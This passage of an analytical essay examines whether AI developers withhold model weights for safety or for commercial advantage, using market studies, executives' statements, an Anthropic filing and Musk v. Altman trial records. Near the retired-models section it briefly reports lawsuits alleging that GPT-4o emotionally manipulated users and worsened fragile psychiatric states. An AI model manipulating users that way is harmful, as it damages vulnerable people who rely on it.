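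Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after releases of open ones. The difference, 0.27 to 0.30 points, would be very unlikely to arise by chance, although the rise after open releases was less certain on its own. Corporate bond yields showed much the same pattern. Björkegren checked whether the difference came from the models' performance, their distance from the frontier or, among the open models, whether a Chinese company had made them. None of these explained it consistently.

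Investors apparently expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but this doesn't show that developers profit from secrecy. Long-term bond yields reflect expectations about growth, inflation and borrowing across the whole country, and Björkegren offers several possible reasons for the pattern. Open models might lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, for example, or investors might expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe. The results also assume that release dates are unrelated to other events that move the market, and 47 releases is a small sample.

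Share prices would be more relevant, because they reflect expected profits, but the results are too noisy to support a conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When Björkegren included all the releases, Google and Amazon did slightly better around the open ones. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so the study could not measure how investors expected open models to affect them.

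According to the same paper, Nvidia's shares fell sharply on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek published R1, and news reports attributed the fall to that release. This complicates the argument that free models increase demand for complements such as chips. Nvidia's shareholders seem to have worried that developers would need fewer chips than expected. A chip company may still gain from openness over time, but its executives can't assume it will.

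### What OpenAI gave as its reasons in 2023

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for secrecy when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as grounds for omitting the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could help it weigh these two considerations against the scientific value of openness.

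The report lists competition first but doesn't say which reason mattered more. The next day, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. He told Kahn that the main reason for the secrecy was that "it is simply a competitive environment".

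These remarks were about technical details, which a company could keep secret while publishing its weights, or publish while withholding its weights. But publishing GPT-4's weights would have revealed at least its size and design, which OpenAI had just refused to disclose. Six weeks later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever replied that the models weren't yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. He said the field was in a "competitive phase", but that safety would become the obvious reason as the models improved.

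The explanation from OpenAI's chief scientist is better evidence than most corporate statements. OpenAI would have looked more admirable if he had given safety as the main reason, but he put commercial reasons first three times, to three different audiences. He may have had a motive for playing down the danger, since OpenAI had just started selling GPT-4 and would not have wanted customers to think it unsafe. Even so, it is hard to see why he would have invented a commercial motive.

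Sutskever's answers also partly support the safety explanation. He told The Verge that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favor openness, because it made no sense to publish something that would eventually be extremely powerful. He told a Stanford audience that above some level of capability, releasing a model would be "obviously irresponsible". He seems to have had commercial reasons for withholding the current model and moral reasons for withholding future ones. Today's flagships are far more capable than GPT-4, so safety may since have become the main reason, as he predicted. A company might also have kept its weights closed for commercial reasons and adopted the safety justification when it became plausible.

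Vincent also reports that some observers suspected OpenAI of hiding GPT-4's training data because it feared copyright lawsuits. Sutskever said that training data was a form of technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the model's size. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material. Fear of lawsuits would be a self-interested reason for secrecy, but it applies more clearly to the data than to the weights.

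### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. Companies must use these filings to warn investors about anything that might seriously damage the business. According to Zhou's summary, Anthropic says outsiders have tried to copy, distill or reverse-engineer its models, sometimes by systematically querying them through the API. It warns that this could make Claude less distinctive and let competitors launch similar products at lower cost, and that copies might lack Anthropic's safety controls and raise national security concerns. It also describes model weights as valuable targets for theft by foreign governments.

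Anthropic thus tells investors that copying threatens both its sales and public safety. The commercial half of this warning deserves some weight, since the company could be liable for misleading them. But companies list many risks in these documents to avoid being sued later, and the order or number of risks is weak evidence of what executives care about. Investors also want to hear about money. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the filing, so that it will sound like a normal company. Amodei wrote his July post for people debating public policy, so he naturally focused on other things.

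In the post, Anthropic still conceded part of the commercial case, acknowledging that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. A company that sells access to closed models can expect to lose some business to that competition. Amodei wanted to address distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures, which would protect Anthropic's investment without banning open models.

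Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also weakens one argument for the commercial explanation, that a company's directors must maximize profits. It states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. They may therefore give up some profit for safety, but the law doesn't specify how much, and it doesn't require them to publish or withhold weights.

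Critics see a commercial motive in the companies' safety arguments as well as in their closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of "regulatory capture", in which large companies support safety rules because the rules make it harder for smaller competitors to release models. A rule can have this effect even if its supporters are sincere.

### Whether profit is the cause

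Profits from closed models don't prove that companies withhold weights for commercial reasons, because a company can profit from a practice it adopted for another reason. Anthropic and OpenAI earn billions of dollars by selling access to models that nobody can download, but they would have earned the same amount if their leaders had withheld the weights purely out of fear of misuse.

Defenders of the commercial explanation can reply that it predicts which companies will publish model weights, which models they will publish first, and when they will change their policies. Sutskever's answers also connect the commercial motive to an actual decision, at least at OpenAI in 2023.

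Commercial advantage could also explain closed weights through survival, even if no one had a commercial motive. A company that sold only models and gave away its best one would struggle to raise money for the next. After a few years it would probably have stopped competing at the frontier or found something else to sell. The companies that remained at the frontier by selling access would then be the ones that had kept their weights, whatever their original reasons. This explains well why withholding weights is common among successful companies that sell access to models, but not why any particular founder chose to do it. It is also a reason not to infer motives from success, because a founder with moral objections to release would have survived just as well as one who cared only about profit.

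The predictions are also less decisive than they look, because the most capable model is usually both the most profitable and the most dangerous. Either motive would lead a company to close its flagship and publish something weaker. A more informative comparison is between companies with equally capable models but different businesses, as in the worked example, because the danger is then the same. Even this comparison is flawed, because founders choose their business, and those who already believed that powerful models should stay closed were unlikely to choose one that depended on giving them away.

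## The mixed explanation, and what evidence could separate the three

A company's executives may think it wrong to publish a dangerous model and also know that publishing it would wreck the business. A mixed explanation has to specify how these two motives combine, because "both matter" fits almost anything a company might do and so can't be tested. The motives could combine in at least three ways.

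### Three ways to combine the motives

Either motive might have been enough without the other. A company in this position would withhold a model's weights for safety even if publishing them were profitable, and for profit even if publishing them were harmless. This would explain why all three companies still withhold the weights of their best models, even though prices, rivals and the models' abilities have changed enormously since GPT-4 came out. Sutskever's answers are evidence against this explanation for OpenAI in 2023, because he said the models of the time weren't capable enough for safety to be the reason. It could still be true of OpenAI today.

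Another possibility is that the norm is real but has lasted because following it hasn't cost the companies money. Executives who sincerely object to publishing weights may not know how strong their objection is, because acting on it has always been profitable. They might drop it if withholding weights began to lose them money. The norm could still affect decisions in which little money is at stake.

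Finally, withholding weights may have begun as a commercial habit and later acquired a moral justification that now influences companies independently, as in March and Olsen's account of arrangements that turn into rules. A company that first sold access because it needed revenue might then keep its weights closed even if publishing them became profitable. Sutskever's answers fit this explanation well, because he gave competition as the present reason and safety as the future one. The timing is a weaker fit, because the forecast in OpenAI's Charter came before the company had an API to protect.

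These versions differ on what would happen if publishing a dangerous model became profitable. A company with two motives, each sufficient on its own, would keep the model closed, and so would one whose old habit had become a conviction. A company that followed the norm only because doing so lost it little money would publish. To distinguish the first two companies, we would need to know their history, in particular whether anyone objected to release on moral grounds before secrecy was profitable.

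A company's motives may also be mixed because its people disagree. The software developer Simon Willison recorded an exchange from early 2025 in which a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights. Altman replied that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view". A policy can last for years because one group supports it for safety and another for revenue, even if nobody in either group has mixed motives.

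### Convergence from opposite directions

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, describes a pattern that fits the mixed explanation. OpenAI, which had long kept its language models closed, released the open model gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its most valuable intellectual property "under wraps", according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). Meta had championed open models at the frontier, but it delayed its largest, Llama Behemoth, and suggested it might not publish future "superintelligence" models. The essay concludes that companies are converging on an "unspoken consensus" to publish models behind the frontier and withhold those at it.

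According to the essay, these choices "aren't just commercial", since both companies publicly cited uncertainty about what frontier models might do. People understand the risks of older models fairly well, but a new model may have undiscovered dangers. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

OpenAI and Meta started from opposite positions and converged on publishing their weaker models and withholding their best. This is informative because if OpenAI had always been closed and Meta always open, their founders' temperaments might have explained the difference. But we can't tell from the convergence why it happened, since either motive would lead a company to the same policy.

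The evidence that the choices aren't just commercial is the companies' own public statements. The essay also argues against precaution, on the grounds that it will leave everyone renting AI from a few large companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". That argument is stronger if precaution keeps the best models closed. If the cause were profit, persuading people to worry less about speculative risks would change little. Anthropic doesn't fit the consensus, since it also withholds its older and weaker models.

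### Causes that are neither conviction nor competition

A company might also withhold weights because it fears being sued. AI Frontiers lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the states that have tried to define or expand developers' liability when other people misuse or modify their models. Many of the proposals exempt cheap models or ones trained with little computing power, so the legal risk rises abruptly near the frontier. A closed developer can show a court that it monitored users and suspended suspicious accounts, which an open developer cannot do. Fear of liability is self-interested, but it would exist even if the company had no rivals. It also means that legislators' safety concerns can keep a model closed even if the company does not share them.

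According to the essay, the law could also turn a practice that companies adopted for profit into a legal duty. This could happen if courts and regulators, who have to decide what counts as reasonable care, treat the customs of closed developers as the standard. So far, those customs are most of what they have had to go by.

Concern about theft is another reason to withhold weights. A company that has told its government and investors that foreign spies want its weights would find it awkward to publish them, whatever its executives thought about openness. This reason is weaker if the company expects a determined government to steal the weights anyway.

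Governments can also apply pressure directly. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after a review by the Trump administration. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was the first US frontier model to go through a government access process before release. If officials want to examine a model that its developer can still switch off, the developer may expect more pressure over a model with released weights, which it can't switch off. But this process is too recent to explain why OpenAI originally closed its models.

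Contracts are a less obvious reason for withholding weights. When OpenAI revised its agreement with Microsoft in October 2025, it announced that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". The word "now" suggests that Microsoft's rights had previously limited what OpenAI could publish. The limit can't have been absolute, because OpenAI had released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August. Still, OpenAI's executives might at times have favored a release that they weren't free to make.

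### Why a closed flagship cannot decide the matter

Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, shows how far an observation should change someone's mind. To compare two explanations, A and B, one can write it as

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the observation if A is true ÷ probability if B is true).

Suppose someone thinks a safety norm and commercial advantage are equally likely to be the reason for closed weights. Under either explanation, a company would very likely withhold its flagship model, say with a probability of 95%. Because that probability is the same for both, seeing one company withhold its flagship leaves the odds at 1 to 1, and so does seeing a second and a third do the same.

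Suppose a company turns down a release that its own staff expect to be profitable. The probability of this might be 60% if the company is following the norm and 20% if it is seeking commercial advantage, because executives sometimes distrust a forecast or miss an opportunity. If the two explanations started at even odds, the odds would become 3 to 1 in favor of the norm, a probability of 75%. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favor of commercial advantage would still favor it, but only by 4 to 3.

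The calculation also works for three explanations. In this table, each explanation starts with a probability of one third, and the refusal is assumed to have a probability of 40% if the mixed explanation is true. All the figures are invented.

| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance it gives to a closed flagship | Probability after seeing one | Chance it gives to refusing a profitable release | Probability after seeing that too |
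|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety norm | 33% | 95% | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| Commercial advantage | 33% | 95% | 33% | 20% | 17% |
| Mixed | 33% | 95% | 33% | 40% | 33% |

The refusal does not strengthen the mixed explanation, because the probability it gave the refusal is only the average of the three. An explanation that allows for every outcome will never be badly wrong, but a rival that made a bolder prediction will become more credible whenever that prediction comes true. Defenders of a mixed view therefore have to say which version they mean.

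Nobody knows the real percentages, so the arithmetic can't settle the dispute. It does help identify evidence worth looking for, which is anything much more likely under one explanation than another. It also shows why the same evidence shouldn't be counted twice. If an executive gives the same reason in five interviews, multiplying the odds by three each time would produce 243 to 1, even though the last four interviews added almost nothing.

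### Five tests

The explanations make different predictions about five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Safety norm | Commercial advantage | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that leaders give in private | They discuss harm and what a responsible developer should do | They discuss rivals, revenue and investors, and mention safety mainly when planning public statements | They discuss both; if a habit became a conviction, money comes first and duty later |
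| Restraint that costs money | They sometimes accept a substantial loss | They hold back only by mistake or for a later gain | They accept the loss if either motive is enough alone, but not if the norm depends on being cheap |
| Response to changed incentives | They keep a model closed until it adds little danger | They publish once rivals have made the model less valuable | They publish once both danger and value have fallen, or later if habit is strong |
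| Conduct of companies with other business models | Developers of equally dangerous models hold back, whatever else they sell | Those that profit from free models publish them | Those that profit publish most models but may withhold the most dangerous |
| Criticism of those who release | They treat publishing a dangerous model as wrong, and publishers feel obliged to justify themselves | They ignore it or complain about lost business | They disapprove, but less so when a partner or ally is responsible |

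Each test has weaknesses. Private messages are more candid than press releases, but people also try to impress their colleagues, and lawyers choose which messages the public reads. Restraint that hurts the business is convincing only if the company expected the harm when it decided. A delay or a canceled product may show that a company takes safety seriously in general without showing why it withholds weights.

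When a company changes its policy, several things have usually changed at once. For example, a strong open-weight rival reduces both the income a company would lose by publishing a similar model and the harm that publishing it would add. The best evidence comes from cases where only the lost income or only the added harm changes.

A company that sells access to closed models benefits when customers distrust open ones, so its criticism of open releases may reflect commercial interest. Criticism is better evidence of a shared norm when the target isn't taking the company's customers, or when employees criticize their own company. The developers do sometimes discuss norms openly. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had begun talking about industry norms for keeping a model's written reasoning faithful to how it reaches its answers,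 and had started joint investigations with researchers from Google, Anthropic and other labs (OpenAI, 2025). A similar effort on weights would be good evidence of a shared norm.

### A hard case: retired models

Retiring a model nearly removes both the commercial and the safety motive for withholding its weights. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says GPT-4 "kind of sucks"*. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, relayed an email from the company saying it would end API access to a standard version, gpt-4-0613, and to GPT-4 Turbo on October 23, 2026. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, confirmed that OpenAI had shut them down that day. OpenAI has still not published GPT-4's weights, although the model now earns it little or nothing and would add little to the dangers of the open-weight models already available.

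During the October 2025 livestream, an anonymous viewer asked whether OpenAI would ever open-source old models such as the original GPT-4. Altman replied, "We might do those as museum artifacts someday," but said GPT-4 was "not a particularly useful open source model" because it was big and not that good. He thought OpenAI could probably build a very small model that was more powerful, and he expected the company to release more models of that kind.

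Altman mentioned neither danger nor competition. He would be unlikely to describe publishing a former flagship as fun if he thought it wrong in itself, so his answer is evidence against a blanket moral rule at OpenAI. It is compatible with a narrower rule, which Altman had suggested in 2023 when he told an audience in Munich that there was probably a performance threshold beyond which developers should stop open-sourcing models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's open-source days for GPT models are over for now*. By late 2025 GPT-4 could reasonably have fallen below such a threshold. But his answer does little to show whether OpenAI withholds weights for safety or for profit, because either motive would allow it to publish a model that is neither dangerous nor valuable.

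Altman's reason, taken at face value, is that almost nobody would benefit. This is plausible, since a company needs no reason to keep weights unreleased, but someone has to propose a release and answer for any problems. A release may also earn the company little goodwill. GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI (2026) retired from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, has far more devoted users. By October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep it available, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign. A separate petition to release its weights under a noncommercial research license had 472 signatures.

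In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months and repeated the pledge in February 2026 (TechBriefly, 2026). He had an unusual incentive, because he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission and would have looked inconsistent if xAI had published nothing. Even so, the release shows that a company competing at the frontier can publish the weights of an old flagship model.

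The terms of that release suggest a commercial reason for caution. xAI's license prohibits using Grok 2 to develop or train other large models, so xAI apparently thought its old model could still help a competitor. GPT-4's weights might likewise reveal design choices that OpenAI still uses. This reason seems weak after more than three years, though only OpenAI knows how much of the design has survived. OpenAI may also have a little revenue to protect, because its retirement policy says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

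Legal risk may matter more. If OpenAI published GPT-4's weights, authors and publishers could search the model for memorized passages without OpenAI's filters or account limits. OpenAI has not given this as a reason, but its lawyers would presumably raise it before any release. The risk would apply to old models as much as new ones.

GPT-4o is a less clear test than GPT-4 because OpenAI has a specific safety concern about it. In the livestream, Altman said people in fragile psychiatric states could get worse while using it. ChatGPT had been switching some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, and anyone with the weights could avoid that safeguard. Several families have sued OpenAI over its chatbot, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o emotionally manipulated users, according to 凤凰网. Publishing the weights could therefore harm vulnerable people and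 also make OpenAI look bad in court.

Campaigners reply that OpenAI itself rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in 2024. Those ratings are a good answer to fears of catastrophe, but they don't address the harm Altman described. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 license, or at least to promise not to delete it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has not responded.

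In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists, which is what the coalition had requested as a fallback. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, so that model may still bring in some money. The earliest Claude models are very unlikely to bring in any. Unless Anthropic fears that attackers would use them to study newer models, a blanket rule or inertia seems a more likely reason for withholding their weights than a separate judgment about each one.

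## What OpenAI's leaders wrote in private: the Musk v. Altman records

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning a commitment to run it as a nonprofit. According to The Decoder, his suit also alleged that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons, not safety. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure.

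The lawsuit made many of the leaders' private messages public. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions (sworn pretrial interviews) of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The leaders wrote the messages to persuade colleagues and donors, and probably didn't expect the public to read them.

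### Before OpenAI had anything to sell

Even before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk that the lab might not open-source all its work. In June 2015 he proposed that its leaders have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the published messages.

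That November, Altman emailed Musk to propose a rule that the board must consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. He wanted the rule in the bylaws and in researchers' employment contracts. OpenAI (2024) published the email while defending itself against Musk. The email supports the safety explanation, because the lab had no product to protect and the rule covered only dangerous technology. But Musk was a prospective donor who worried about AI, so Altman also had a reason to sound careful. Musk replied about the legal structure and did not address the rule.

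Sutskever gave a fuller argument on January 2, 2016. Someone had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever replied. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable before people have time to react. He argued that if this could happen, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI.

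Sutskever concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied only "Yup" five minutes later.

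In this email, openness is in OpenAI's own interest, and the reason for secrecy is safety. OpenAI was competing with much richer laboratories for a small number of researchers. Three weeks earlier, Altman had warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. A lab that let its researchers publish could hope to attract people even when rivals offered them more money.

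The email also shows that at least one founder objected to full openness on safety grounds years before OpenAI had a model to sell. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's leaders invented the safety argument later to excuse a profitable habit. It is weaker evidence for a norm of withholding, because Sutskever was predicting consequences and writing about research in general, not weights. His "totally OK" also sounds as if he expected reproach, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test suggests that the norm he recognized in 2016 favored sharing.

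Brockman gave a public version of the same policy that March, when a fact checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. His draft answer, which Musk approved, was that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". This matches the safety part of Sutskever's email. Brockman had received that email too, and his answer may have been sincere, but it left out the part about recruitment.

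By 2017 the founders were writing mostly about money and computing power. In July Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed completely and suggested that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. Theft was another early concern, but in this exchange it led them to discuss OpenAI's structure rather than whether to publish less.

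### The plan to release a model in 2022

By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to its models, and its leaders were worried about Stability AI, which published the weights of its own. On October 1 that year, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about "open source strategy". The email came out through the lawsuit, and Willison (2026) published a paragraph of it. Altman wanted to build a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

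Altman was proposing to use a free model against competitors, including startups that still had to raise money. OpenAI could give that model away because it had a much better one. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in her deposition that OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to its board that summer.

The email is strong evidence of a commercial motive for releasing a weak model, but it isn't direct evidence of a motive for withholding a strong one. Altman could have wanted both to release a GPT-3 equivalent to hurt competitors and to withhold GPT-4 because he thought it dangerous.

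Still, the email is evidence about GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered only through its API since 2020. If Altman was willing to let anyone run an equally capable model at home, he can't have thought by late 2022 that GPT-3's abilities were too dangerous to release. Yet OpenAI didn't publish GPT-3's weights, and danger is a poor explanation for that, as it is for withholding the weights of the retired GPT-4.

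Text messages from the same year show that other OpenAI leaders shared Altman's thinking. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath (2026) quotes an exchange between Sutskever and Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati thought OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers. She wanted to bring its technology to as many people as possible, which she believed would help it keep its lead and reduce competition in the long term.

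Murati objected to one version of the plan, in which OpenAI would rush out a model within a couple of weeks, at any cost, because it had heard that Stability was about to release a similar one. She wrote that this was "not in line at all with my motivations". She may have been thinking of safety checks or quality, or she may have disliked letting a rival set OpenAI's timetable. Her objection shows that at least one executive thought some reasons for a release were unacceptable. But she didn't object to reducing competition, which she had just listed among the benefits.

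The texts fit Sutskever's public remarks about GPT-4 a few months later, and they make it less likely that he was exaggerating the commercial motive to make the model seem safe. They also show that he didn't object to openness for weaker models, since he wanted OpenAI to use open releases more aggressively against Stability.

Another exchange from October 2022 suggests that Altman's remark about funding was serious. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to invest in competitors. Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, whether he would buy shares on condition that he didn't back other developers of large models. Both the open release and the investor promises were meant to leave rivals with less money.

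OpenAI did not carry out the plan then, and released no open-weight language model until gpt-oss, almost three years later. The email therefore shows what Altman wanted and the reasons he thought would persuade the board, but not that those reasons decided OpenAI's policy.

### Whether deterring rivals could serve safety

Altman's plan could have had a safety purpose. Someone who believes that powerful open models are dangerous might want fewer companies to make them. If a free GPT-3 equivalent had kept the next Stability from raising money, that company might never have published something as capable as GPT-4. With fewer well-funded competitors, companies might also have felt less pressure to release models before testing them properly. On this view, OpenAI would have accepted a small risk from releasing a weak model to avoid a larger risk from stronger ones.

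The plan's details don't fit this purpose very well. Altman hoped to discourage releases of "similarly-powerful" models, but OpenAI would have given everyone that level of capability itself, so people who wanted to misuse it could still have done so. Any safety benefit would have come only later, if at all, from rivals running out of money before they could build something stronger. The plan would also have made fundraising harder for every new developer, including a cautious one that intended to keep its weights closed. The investor promises had the same flaw, since Brockman's condition covered all competitors building large models, however careful they were.

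Altman was writing to the board of a nonprofit with a formal duty to humanity. Toner and at least one other director, Tasha McCauley, later complained that he had resisted adding an AI safety expert to the board. If he had seen the release as a safety measure, saying so would have strengthened his case with them. The paragraph that Willison published gives only competitive reasons. Altman may have discussed risks elsewhere in the email or at the board meeting he mentioned, but the omission still makes competition the more likely main motive for this proposal.

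### What OpenAI told the jury

At the trial, the two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had ever had a duty to be open. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo replied in closing that OpenAI's founding charter required its leaders to open-source their technology and put safety first, and that they had done neither (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Molo treated openness and safety as parts of a single duty, whereas Sutskever had expected them to conflict.

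Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer on May 4, 2026, Brockman testified that OpenAI had not open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there, but that it open-sources some today. KTVU, a local television station, reported his answers in *Live updates*, its running account of the trial. The testimony helped OpenAI's defense because it weakened any complaint that the company had abandoned an earlier practice of open-sourcing its technology.

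The first answer is hard to accept as it stands, because OpenAI released Gym, a free, open-source toolkit for training AI agents, in 2016, while Musk was on the board. Brockman may have meant only OpenAI's most advanced systems, or KTVU may have left out a qualification. Either way, his answer doesn't explain why OpenAI withholds weights today, since nobody seems to have asked him that.

Brockman also owned a share of OpenAI worth about $30 billion. In 2017, while writing in his journal about whether OpenAI should become a for-profit company, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" He said in his deposition that the mission came first but that the money "definitely mattered". The journal entry shows a personal motive for the for-profit change, but it bears on closed weights only indirectly, to the extent that his shares are worth more when customers have to pay for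 access.

Brockman testified that he disliked Musk's 2018 proposal to move the work to Tesla, partly because Musk meant to do it in secret, and that he feared the project would become adversarial. Someone can object to a secret project and still want to keep a model's weights closed, as OpenAI does when it announces a model and sells access to it.

OpenAI gave a more direct explanation in its closing argument on May 14. According to KTVU's summary, OpenAI had publicly removed the open-source mission from its "certification", presumably its certificate of incorporation, in 2022, and Altman explained that openness would accelerate competitors' progress. This fits his email to the board from the same year, and it is striking that OpenAI offered a competitive reason while defending itself against a charge of greed. But the wording is KTVU's paraphrase, and a company might also want to slow its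 competitors because it fears an unsafe race.

### Who chose the documents

Lawyers decided which of the many thousands of messages the jury would see. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required them to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m., but not the messages that neither side had wanted to use. Both sides were looking for evidence about promises to Musk and the change to a for-profit structure, so the unpublished messages could include a long internal debate about the dangers of publishing GPT-4's weights that neither side found useful.

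The selection of documents probably also exaggerates how far the concerns of OpenAI's leaders shifted from danger to competition. OpenAI published the 2016 email, in which Sutskever worries about safety, because it shows that Musk had accepted less openness. The 2022 messages about hurting rivals came out through the lawsuit and suited Musk's claim that OpenAI had become a commercial company. The shift may still be real, since OpenAI had much more to lose by 2022.

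In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI complained that Musk had "cherry-picked" from Brockman's journal, and it printed longer extracts. For example, Musk's filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavor. The fuller notes show that he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation that would still be philanthropic. OpenAI was right that this quotation was selective, but its post covered events in 2017 and 2018 and offered no missing context for the 2022 email or texts.

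OpenAI has also trimmed quotations. When OpenAI (2024) first used Sutskever's 2016 email against Musk, the main text of its post ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. The quotation showed that Sutskever thought it acceptable not to share the science, but left out his self-interested reason for sharing it in the meantime.

On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding commitment to Musk. Even a ruling on that question would have addressed what they owed him, not why they kept the weights closed.

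The records also reveal very little about Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that Musk called him a "jackass" at a staff meeting in 2018 for saying that a race to build powerful AI would be unsafe. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden trophy of a donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The gift suggests that Amodei cared about safety well before he ran Anthropic, but it doesn't show what he and his colleagues there have written to one another about Claude's weights.

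## Times when holding back cost the companies something

Executives can easily profess concern about safety, even in private. Giving up income is harder, so a company that turns down a profitable release offers better evidence of its motives than one that only talks about caution. Economists call this a costly signal. According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), Spence brought the idea into economics in 1973 to explain why someone might rationally take a degree in a field they are unlikely to work in. The degree can still be worth taking because it shows employers that the graduate was able enough to finish it.

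Bearing a cost to hold back a model doesn't prove that a company's motive is selfless. According to signaling theory, rational people bear a cost only when they expect to gain more than they lose. Economists have used the theory to explain lavish advertising and corporate social responsibility programs. A company might likewise hold back a model for the sake of its reputation.

When a company expects to lose more by holding a model back than it gains in reputation, its restraint is evidence that it cares about preventing harm. Suppose it expects to lose profit C and to gain a reputation worth R with customers, recruits, investors and regulators. A company that cares only about profit holds back when R > C, while one that also puts a value H on the harm it prevents holds back when R + H > C. If C is 10 and R is 12, both companies hold back, so an observer learns nothing about H. If C is 10,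 R is 4 and H is 8, only the company that cares about harm holds back.

A case is relevant to closed weights only if the company withheld the weights themselves, not just access to the model, and gave up more than it gained in reputation. A company that delays a chatbot for three months loses three months of sales, but it does so by withholding access. If it sells access and keeps the weights, it loses only what it would have earned by publishing them, which may be nothing.

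### GPT-2 in 2019

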